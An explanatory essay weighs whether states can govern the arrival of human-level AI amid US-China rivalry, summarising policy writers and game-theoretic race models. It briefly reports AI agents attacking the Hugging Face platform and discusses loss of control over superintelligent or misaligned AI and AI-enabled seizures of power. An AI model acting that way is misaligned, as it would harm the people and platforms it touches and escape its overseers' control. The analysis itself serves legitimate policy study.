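# Can humanity govern the transition to human-level AI in a time of geopolitical conflict?

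## What the question asks and the two main answers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Several companies are trying to build it, and the heads of some of them expect to succeed within a few years. AI governance covers the laws, treaties, standards and company rules people use to try to steer such systems. One of its central questions is whether the world's institutions could manage the arrival of AGI. This is harder now because the United States and China, which lead in AI, are strategic rivals, and wars and broken diplomatic ties have damaged the channels through which states usually handle common problems.

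Pessimists answer that institutions are too weak, slow and divided to govern the transition. Optimists answer that the ability to govern can grow along with AI. A smaller group rejects the idea that human-level AI will arrive suddenly and expects AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to adapt.

### Terms and a checklist

Writers define AGI differently. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse define it as a system that outperforms at least 90% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses "powerful AI" to mean a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times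 human speed. Amodei's standard is more demanding, so AI could meet the first definition well before the second, and two people who disagree about how long institutions have may partly be talking about different events. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human, although the Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general.

The transition is the period of years in which AI goes from assisting people to matching or exceeding them across most work. Governance capacity is what states and institutions would need in order to steer it, and it breaks down into five abilities:

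- Noticing: officials learn of a dangerous capability or an accident while they can still act on it. Regulators largely rely on what developers report about themselves, according to the British policy institute Chatham House (2026), because they lack the computing power to test the leading models independently.
- Deciding: someone with authority chooses a response at the pace of events. The US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice may have been part of the reason.
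- Agreeing: states, or factions within a state, settle on common rules despite different interests.
- Enforcing: somebody makes the rules stick. This takes verification, meaning ways for the parties to check that the others are keeping an agreement, and some cost for those who break it.
- Correcting in time: institutions find and repair their own errors before the damage becomes permanent. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) recount in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

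Strength in one ability does little to make up for weakness in another. For example, a government that notices a danger early but cannot agree with anyone on a response is not much safer than one that notices it late.

The conflicts of the mid-2020s most directly affect whether states can agree on rules and enforce them. The United States and China compete for the lead in AI, chips and military power, though in November 2024 their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began in February 2022, cut off much of the ordinary diplomacy between Russia and the West and made drones a central weapon of war. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, after negotiators and inspectors had spent years trying to contain Iran's nuclear programme peacefully. The United States has also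 withdrawn from the World Health Organization, climate accords and parts of the international human rights system, and has cut foreign aid, while China strengthens its own parallel institutions, as Chatham House describes.

### The pessimistic argument

The idea behind the pessimistic argument is older than the current AI boom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared people facing the prospect of superintelligent machines to small children playing with a bomb. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he added that states have limited ability to stop determined individuals, and that the world has no reliable way to solve problems that need every major power to cooperate. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, an idea that goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Amodei's essay also opens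 with Sagan, and calls it "deeply unclear" whether human social and political systems are mature enough for what is coming.

Applied to AGI in a time of conflict, the argument has five premises:

1. A safe transition needs rival states to coordinate, above all the United States and China.
2. The institutions that would have to do this are weak and slow.
3. Conflict blocks the trust that an agreement would need.
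4. The time is short.
5. Some mistakes are permanent, so nobody can learn from them by trial and error.

If all five are true, states will probably govern the transition badly even if nearly everyone involved wants to avoid a disaster.

Coordination is needed because of the AI race, in which each side speeds up for fear that the other will get there first. Amodei argues that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on, and nobody has an enforcement mechanism that could persuade them to stop. He therefore calls stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". But he is also sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for biological weapons. He proposes instead that democracies deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and use the resulting lead of a few years to build AI more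 carefully. If that plan would work, the first premise is false, because a lead over the rival would make a safe transition possible without an agreement.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much a lead is worth. Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip controls as a modest and reasonable measure but a poor way to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, since publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Amodei's estimate is about China's ability to make frontier chips in quantity, while theirs is about how soon anyone can use what the best companies recently had, so both could be right. A chip lead might allow time to build the next generation of models carefully while doing little to prevent misuse of the current one. It could also deepen a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, leaving both worse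 off. Amodei wants democracies to outclass autocracies militarily, which is unlikely to reassure China's government.

Chatham House gives the fullest recent account of how weak institutions and conflict hinder cooperation on AI. It names four barriers and calls such cooperation "near impossible" under present conditions.

The first barrier is geopolitical deadlock. The United States, home to most of the leading companies, sees no reason to bind them by international agreement when it could regulate them at home, and it now prefers to shield them from regulation altogether. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to training processes or confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Middle powers worry about losing access to the technology and no longer want strict rules.

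The second is weakened institutions. International bodies mostly lack enforcement powers, the UN's search for consensus tends to produce only what its least willing members will accept, and the diplomats who would have to negotiate on AI are still largely unaware of what it could do. The European Union has passed an AI law, but few other governments have copied it.

The third barrier is an imbalance between the public and private sectors. Industry estimates put the 2026 capital spending of the largest cloud companies at $527 billion. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, and Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which according to Chatham House is less than major AI companies spend in a week. These figures somewhat overstate the imbalance, because most of the corporate money buys buildings and chips, and a regulator with legal authority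 to demand information does not need to match it. But regulators do need that authority, along with skilled staff and enough computing power to run their own tests, and Chatham House finds them short of all three.

Chatham House calls the fourth barrier "knowledge collapse". Trust in media, government and science has fallen across democracies, people follow different sources of information, and companies own most of the technical evidence about how their models behave. Governments that cannot agree on what counts as evidence will struggle to agree on a risk assessment, and later to agree on whether somebody has broken a deal.

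To illustrate the premise about time, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what 1925 to 2025 would have looked like at the speed they expect from AI that can replace human researchers, which is a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The Manhattan Project would have begun three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, with 20 minutes for President Kennedy to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Human thought, election calendars and notice periods would not speed up with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of ordinary technical change during which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The illustration shows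 how a tenfold acceleration would affect decision-making, but forecasters differ widely on whether one is coming.

Several kinds of mistakes could be impossible to correct afterward. A group that used AI to seize a government might copy one perfectly loyal AI system across its army and civil service, and so never face the desertions and succession struggles that have ended earlier dictatorships. Amodei worries about a runaway advantage, in which each generation of AI helps to build the next and whoever is ahead becomes impossible to catch, and about a biological attack with casualties in the millions. The premise requires only that enough such events are possible to make trial and error a bad method, not that they are likely.

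Amodei runs Anthropic, a frontier developer, meaning one of the few companies that build the most capable AI models. Anthropic would lose heavily if governments halted the technology, so his claim that nobody can halt it deserves less weight. His doubts about the maturity of human institutions fit less well with his commercial interest and probably deserve more. He doesn't accept the pessimists' conclusion, and thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

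### The optimistic argument

Optimists need not deny that institutions are weak today. Their claim is about how quickly that could change, and it rests on three premises:

1. Accidents teach. A failure that frightens governments without crippling them breaks the resistance to rules.
2. AI supplies better tools for noticing dangers, making decisions, striking bargains and enforcing them.
3. Shared danger creates shared interests, even between rivals.

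Chatham House, though pessimistic about the present, also supports the premise about accidents. It observes that international regimes have rarely come from foresight. The Chernobyl disaster led to international norms on nuclear safety and duties of disclosure, and the 2008 financial crisis led to stronger capital requirements for banks and coordinated supervision. Experts had understood both risks for years. A crisis shortens deliberation, weakens those who hold vetoes and makes inaction look worse than cooperation. An AI accident with this effect would be a warning shot, serious enough to change policy but not so serious that recovery is impossible. The July 2026 break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, is an obvious candidate.

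This premise gives the argument only limited support, for two reasons. In Chatham House's reading of history, crises often produce some governance but do not reliably produce good governance, and the outcome depends on what people have prepared beforehand. The fourth barrier also remains when something goes wrong. Many countries could measure the radioactive fallout from Chernobyl, but the decisive records of an AI failure may be on one company's servers, and rival governments could draw opposite lessons from the same event.

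The case for better tools comes mostly from MacAskill and Moorhouse. They expect AI to check facts and arguments, forecast the effects of policies and advise officials. They also describe AI delegates that could look at each side's secrets, work out a deal, report only its terms and keep no record of anything else. This would help because negotiators often cannot reach a good agreement without revealing something that weakens their position. They imagine treaties being enforced by AI systems that monitor compliance in ways both parties can verify, and by automated armies whose owners have verifiably bound them to respect the treaty.

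Such tools would directly address the commitment problem, in which two sides would both gain from a deal but neither can trust the other to keep it later. Most of them do not exist yet, and several could do harm as easily as good. A technology that lets two states bind themselves permanently can also lock them into a treaty that both come to regret, or make a threat of retaliation more credible. Better surveillance could expose dissidents as well as secret weapons programmes. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss these dangers at length, so they are not simple optimists.

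They argue that the United States and China have shared interests because, if AGI makes the world enormously richer, a modest share of the gains is worth more than a gamble on all of them. They suggest that both countries might prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. This reasoning assumes diminishing returns. If a state values a share *x* of the world's resources at √*x*, a certain fifth is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a one-in-five chance of the whole is worth only 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If the value instead rises in direct proportion to the share, both options are worth 0.2, and the case for a deal has to rest on other benefits, such as avoiding a war or an accident. The argument therefore works for leaders who want prosperity and security, but much less well for a leader who wants supremacy for its own sake or who believes that the runner-up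 will end up with nothing regardless of any treaty.

Timing is also a problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves point out that both sides have a reason to sign only while neither knows who will win, because a state that already has superintelligence gains nothing by sharing. But the AI tools that could make the promise binding may arrive only late in the race, when the likely winner is already clear. In that case, the two sides would have to sign before those tools were available and rely on older methods of enforcement in the meantime.

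This leads to the most useful distinction in their paper, between problems that can wait for AI help and problems that cannot. Someone might reason that only one task matters now, making sure that superintelligent AI does what people intend, because such a system could then solve everything else. For some problems MacAskill and Moorhouse agree. Searching by hand for new drugs makes less sense if AI will soon do it far faster, and nanotechnology will probably arrive late enough to leave most of the preparation until then. They give three reasons why other problems cannot wait:

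- The problem may arrive before the AI that could solve it. A group could seize power with the help of moderately capable AI, and would then control the more capable systems that might have been used to stop it.
- The opportunity to act may close early. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, terms of office run for years, and early precedents last. The main treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.
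- Early work affects what help there will be. It can bring useful AI tools forward by some months, train officials to use them, and influence whether a handful of people or a wide public has access.

Much of the work of building governance capacity cannot wait for AI to improve. Some methods of detection and enforcement may get better without separate effort as AI advances, but people still need time to negotiate the agreement those methods would serve, set up the institution that would run them and choose who holds office. The optimistic argument therefore depends on people doing this work before the tools are ready. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend, among other things, that governments let civil servants in sensitive posts use the best models, and that people agree in advance on a trigger that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as the point at which AI has automated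 half of the work of machine learning researchers.

### AI as normal technology

Both arguments assume that the transition will be fast. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They argue that AI will change economies and societies over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies.

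The mechanism has four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn to work with them, and then organisations, laws and habits adapt. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives the example of language models, which led to AI code editors, then to individuals writing simple apps for themselves, and might end in extremely personalised software. Each stage has its own speed limits, and a better model removes only some of them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in September 2025, stresses that the prediction is compatible with continued rapid progress in AI capabilities. Benefits and harms appear when people deploy AI, and individuals, firms and governments have many chances to intervene at that stage.

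On this view, the premise that time is short is wrong, or at least much exaggerated, so rivals do not need to strike a grand bargain. There is some historical support for this. The journalist Derek Thompson paraphrases two of its proponents as saying that a technology normally passes through an early period of "safety chaos" before regulators impose order, as happened in American meatpacking and coal mining.

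Kapoor and Narayanan accept, however, that slow adoption offers little protection against deliberate misuse. An attacker does not have to wait for a hospital to reorganise its workflow. They rely instead on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. This includes patching software, helping schools and power grid operators find weaknesses in their systems, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They prefer resilience to nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous models out of most people's hands and can be defeated by a single change, such as a sudden drop in the cost of training. But resilience requires legislators to fund it and many agencies to work together, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government is not known for competence at such things. The pessimists' argument also starts from the weakness of institutions.

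Their sharpest critics are the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates dramatically. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasters' organisation, the AI Futures Project, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits exist. The two sides have agreed on what would settle much of the dispute. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published by the magazine Asterisk in November 2025, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework will have failed if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. Both sides also want governments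 to build the expertise to track AI, and both regard a secret intelligence explosion as dangerous.

### What each kind of evidence can test

Researchers can't examine all of these premises with a single method. The claim that some mistakes are permanent is the hardest to examine because the events it concerns have not happened, so researchers can only use analogies and study the details of particular dangers. The other claims are easier to check against evidence, including results from crisis exercises, in which people play officials or company leaders facing an invented emergency.

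| Kind of evidence | What researchers can test with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | Whether rivalry alone pushes cautious actors into taking risks, and when cooperation pays | Whether real leaders reason like the players in the model |
| Historical cases | Whether rivals have controlled dangerous technologies despite distrust, and whether accidents led to better rules | How closely AI resembles those technologies |
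| Statistics | How often treaties work, how long they take, and whether prepared institutions do better | Whether past averages hold for a much faster change |
| Crisis exercises | How people notice, decide and bargain under time pressure | What they would do with real lives and careers at stake |
| The record of governments to December 2026 | How weak institutions are now, how far conflict has blocked agreement, and what officials do after an accident | How they would act in the face of a larger danger |
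| Surveys and forecasts | How much time informed people expect, and what rules the public would support | Whether the forecasts are right |
| Engineering studies | Whether rivals could check an agreement without exposing their secrets | Whether they would want one |
| Experiments with AI tools | Whether AI help improves forecasts, decisions and negotiations | Whether leaders would use it and trust it in time |

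## What models of rivalry predict

The pessimistic argument relies on the idea that rivalry pushes even cautious governments and companies into risks they would rather avoid. Game theorists test the logic of such claims by writing down what each side wants and can do, then looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side can do better by changing only its own. These models can show which beliefs and circumstances a race depends on, and so what would have to change to stop one, but they can't show how real leaders will behave.

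### How a close race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

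A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The variable *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by *D*. The runner-up has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − *e*, so it expects *s*(1 − *e*).
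- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It then wins and expects about *s* − *D*.

The runner-up gains by overtaking when *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore take precautions only up to *s* = *D*/*e*, or full safety once *D* is at least as large as *e*, without giving the runner-up a reason to gamble.

With a lead of 0.4 and maximum enmity, the leader stops at *s* = 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls to 0.5 while the technology and the lead stay the same, the leader can raise *s* to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

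A wider lead increases safety in this model, which supports Amodei's proposal to use chip controls to gain time. But the controls may also raise enmity, and they help only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than the enmity. If they raised *D* from 0.4 to 0.5 and *e* from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall to 0.625 and the chance of disaster would rise from 20% to 37.5%.

The model's least intuitive result concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

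| Enmity | µ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In both rows, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team has no special reason to take risks if it doesn't know that it is behind or that a rival is close. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners on safety whenever another team is close behind. Publishing capabilities is therefore more dangerous than keeping them private when enmity is high or skill matters a great deal, but it can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little.

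This result counts against transparency only for information about capability. The teams in the model cannot see how careful their rivals are, and they cannot make a deal. An inspector who confirmed that a rival was keeping its precautions would provide information the model leaves out. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

The number of competitors matters too. With enmity at 1, µ at 2 and capabilities public, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. An agreement between the United States and China that left half a dozen companies racing one another would remove only part of the pressure.

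These percentages depend on three assumptions, so they are not forecasts. The assumptions are that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, that each unit of safety slows a team by the same amount, and that only the winner's choices matter. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe by default should expect much lower numbers, but should still expect them to rise as the race gets closer.

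Miles Brundage describes some evidence for the mechanism in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each stated in a policy that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies had also shortened outside testing of new models to days or weeks, though two years earlier they had sometimes held a model back for many months. Brundage attributes some, but not all, of this change to safety teams becoming more practised.

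### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The teams in that model choose how careful to be, but they can't stay out of the race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), also written for RAND, models two countries that each choose between steady and accelerated development. The country that reaches AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the steady country's chance drops to *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, the expected harm from an AGI built in a hurry.

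A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, and winning is worth *A* − *B* more than coming second. Its gain from racing is therefore *g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and which game the two countries are playing depends on whether *g* is larger than *c*.

Take *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, which makes *g* = 2. If the shared danger is small, say *c* = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff first in each pair:

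| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by racing whether China restrains itself (7 against 6) or races (5 against 3). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 5, although each would have got 6 if both had restrained themselves.

If the danger is larger, with *c* = 3 and everything else the same, the payoffs change:

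| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to chase a hare if they doubt the other will stay. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint (6 against 5) and racing is still the best reply to racing (3 against 1), so either outcome is stable once the two countries reach it.

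Suppose the United States believes that China will hold back with probability *q*. Restraint is worth 6*q* + 1(1 − *q*) and racing is worth 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*), so restraint is better when *q* is above two thirds. In general, the threshold in this model is *g*/*c*, the gain from racing divided by the shared danger. If *c* were 10, with *g* unchanged, the threshold would fall to 20%. In the prisoner's dilemma *g*/*c* is greater than 1, so racing is better in a single round however much the United States trusts China.

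Both governments also have to recognise the danger. If Washington thinks *c* is 1 while Beijing thinks it is 3, Washington races whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, expecting this, races as well. A warning shot that convinced only one government would therefore not stop the race. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, but say a fuller model should include differing perceptions.

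Another simplification may make restraint look worse than it is. The cost *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country whose rival is already racing adds no danger by joining in. If a second racer added more than 2 to the cost in the example, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival was racing.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. But on those assumptions, a race could also provoke a war between great powers, end in a loss of control over the AI, and undermine liberal democracy at home. Anyone who expects a prize worth racing for should therefore also expect a large *c*. This is a good reply to people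 who take superintelligence seriously as a weapon, but it is less persuasive to a leader who believes in the prize and thinks the technology will be easy to control.

### Repeated play and a final prize

Governments deal with each other for decades, and repeated dealings can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the first table describes a single year, and each country threatens to race forever if the other ever does. A country that cheats gains one point this year (7 instead of 6) and loses one point in every later year (5 instead of 6). If it values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, the later losses add up to δ/(1 − δ). Neither country gains by cheating if this total is at least 1, which requires δ to be at least 0.5.

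The threat of punishment works only if neither side knows which year is the last. If both knew, they would race in that year because no punishment could follow. They would then have no future cooperation to lose by racing the year before, so they would race that year too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier year.

A prize that looks decisive and final weakens cooperation in a similar way, because nobody could punish the winner afterwards. It also makes cheating more tempting. If racing alone were worth 15 instead of 7, the δ needed for cooperation would rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

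Abraham and colleagues built this into their model by letting AGI arrive with some probability *h* in each round and end the game. Until then, both countries collect ordinary returns from AI. If each country sticks to one course throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

*h*/(1 − *h*) × (*g* − *c*) < *r*,

where *r* is how much more a country earns in the meantime by developing steadily than by racing alone. With *g* − *c* = 1, as in the first table, and *r* = 0.25, restraint survives only while the chance of AGI in the next round is below 20%. Cooperation gets harder as AGI comes to look closer, which is one reason to negotiate early.

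The doubtful part is *r*, because steady development has to benefit a country more, until AGI arrives, than racing while the other does not. In a market that rewards whoever has the best model, it may well not. A threat of retaliation makes this requirement easier to meet. If AGI is unlikely enough in any one round, steady development by both countries then only has to benefit them more than racing by both.

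Root (2026), in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a bleaker result. In the model, cooperation between the United States and China brings the highest economic growth, but in a single round both countries choose to sabotage each other. Root then added repeated rounds, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition strengthened the incentive to compete. The model left room for cooperation only after Root included dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse and misaligned AI. The result on repetition contradicts the textbook one, in which repeated rounds make cooperation easier, so knowing that rivals will meet again is not enough to be reassuring. But Root agrees with Abraham and colleagues that a shared danger has to be large before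 restraint becomes attractive.

### Why states that want peace may still fight

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of the security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The dilemma arises because a rival cannot be sure that a state is arming only for defence. Jervis argued that it gets worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when preparations for defence look the same as preparations for attack.

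AI meets the second condition about as badly as any technology. A model that finds flaws in software can help repair or exploit them, and the same data centre can serve both hospitals and an army. Spies could count missiles, but much of what matters in AI is hidden in datasets, private code and computing clusters, as Sarah Kreps points out in the RAND collection. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe therefore propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. That would reduce the dilemma without limiting how capable the systems become.

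It is less clear whether AI favours attackers. James Fearon guesses that it will help defenders on the battlefield, because invading troops have to cross open ground, where better surveillance exposes them. But AI could favour attackers who use biological weapons, because one successful attacker may be able to infect people everywhere.

The commitment problem comes from a puzzle that Fearon set out in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). Wars are costly, so there is nearly always a settlement that both sides should prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, the stronger state has a 60% chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the stronger state and 40 − 10 = 30 to the weaker. Any settlement that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 is better for both.

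Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational states might fail to settle their disputes. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to bluff. The other is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain later.

A race to AGI could produce a severe version of the commitment problem. Suppose everyone expects the stronger state to have AGI next year, and that this would raise its chance of winning a war to 90%. It would then accept nothing below 80, leaving its rival with at most 20. The rival can expect 30 by fighting now. The stronger state may sincerely promise to keep today's terms, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it had AGI. If AGI is coming soon, even generous concessions beforehand may not make up the difference, so the weaker state has a reason to start a preventive war against a rival that hasn't threatened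 it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this creates a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible prizes are commitment problems, not a separate cause of war. Rivals could draw lots for such a prize or compensate the loser, if they could trust the winner to honour the result. The argument would also apply to superintelligence, which some people think rivals cannot share because only one side can have it first.

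The danger in the example depends on a shift in power that is large, fast and visible in advance. If AGI raised the stronger state's chance of winning to only 65%, its rival could still get as much as 45 next year, and a peaceful deal could hold. If AI spreads over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the shift would be gradual and the two sides could adjust their bargain as it happened.

### The dispute over racing now

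Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply much of this theory to American policy in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They see three risks in a race. The United States might lose it. The race might cause a war, by encouraging states to automate nuclear decisions and by making it hard to tell who is ahead. And humanity might lose control of superintelligent AI, because racing takes time and resources from safety work and encourages secrecy.

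They also doubt that China is racing. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's government does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. This matters in a stag hunt because a United States that wrongly believes a race is under way can start one. But the evidence is mostly about public behaviour, and a well-hidden Chinese programme might look much the same from outside.

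In the RAND collection, Fearon questions how much a country would gain by winning a race to AGI. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. AGI could take that security away from a major power only by making possible a strike that destroyed all of its nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A disarming strike would consist of thousands of steps that nobody could test together beforehand, and a few surviving submarines or mobile launchers could still destroy cities. A defence would have to cope with decoys, weapons that change course unpredictably and perhaps bombs smuggled across the border.

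If Fearon is right, coming second is much less frightening than advocates of racing suppose. Raising *B* from 2 to 7 in the first table cuts the gain from racing from 2 to 0.75. This is less than the shared danger of 1, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The shift in power that might provoke a preventive war also shrinks. Fearon lowers the estimate of what a winner would gain, while Rendall and colleagues raise the estimate of what everyone could lose, but they arrive at a similar policy.

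Fearon's argument has limits, some of which he acknowledges. It applies to states with well-hidden nuclear forces, but much less to Taiwan. He makes an exception for AI that could manipulate minds on a large scale, and he takes no position on AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, notes that a government might attack because it fears a rival is about to gain a disarming capability, even if no such capability is possible.

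Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be more dangerous. Kreps thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because nobody knows what rivals can do, and compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. On this view, a faster race could be safer if governments can follow one another's progress through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger, because it leads developers to skip precautions.

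Kreps is mainly concerned with war through miscalculation, while Brundage gives more weight to accidents and misuse. The result from *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that openness about capabilities could reduce the risk of such a war but increase the risk of accidents and misuse. Kreps's proposal also requires competitors to stay open while they hurry, and she concedes that a state that reveals its progress may lose out if its rival hides. That makes Brundage's position safer to plan around, although he would have to explain how a slower race avoids years of mutual suspicion.

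A different proposal is to deter racing by threatening sabotage. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, put it forward in 2025. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. As TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* explains, a state that saw a rival approaching a monopoly on superintelligence would probably threaten cyberattacks on its data centres. If every state expects this, the threat should deter them all from seeking a monopoly.

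The threat of sabotage could deter a country from racing even if sabotage were not certain. In the first table, a country gets 7 from racing alone and 6 from restraint. If sabotage would leave it with 3, a chance of sabotage above one in four makes restraint the better choice. But rivals would have to notice the project in time, be able to stop it, and be willing to accept the consequences.

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over an activity that looks harmless. They add that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, so nobody can rule out such a bombing.

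Mueller points out that covert sabotage is hard to punish, and so hard to deter, because the victim may not be able to prove who did it. In earlier work with RAND colleagues, he observed that a losing state might accept retaliation in kind, since it would be trading damage to its own programme for damage to a better one. Each side could then have a reason to sabotage the other well before anyone was close to a monopoly, which is roughly what happens in Root's single-round game.

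A threat would be more stabilising if everyone knew what would trigger it. Brundage distinguishes pressure on a state that has broken well-defined safety standards from a strike made partly because no such standards exist. The threat of sabotage therefore works best as a way to enforce an agreement and is a poor replacement for one. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new military uses of AI, whichever country is ahead. One advantage is that a country able to cope with coming second has less to gain from racing.

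### What changes as AI becomes more capable

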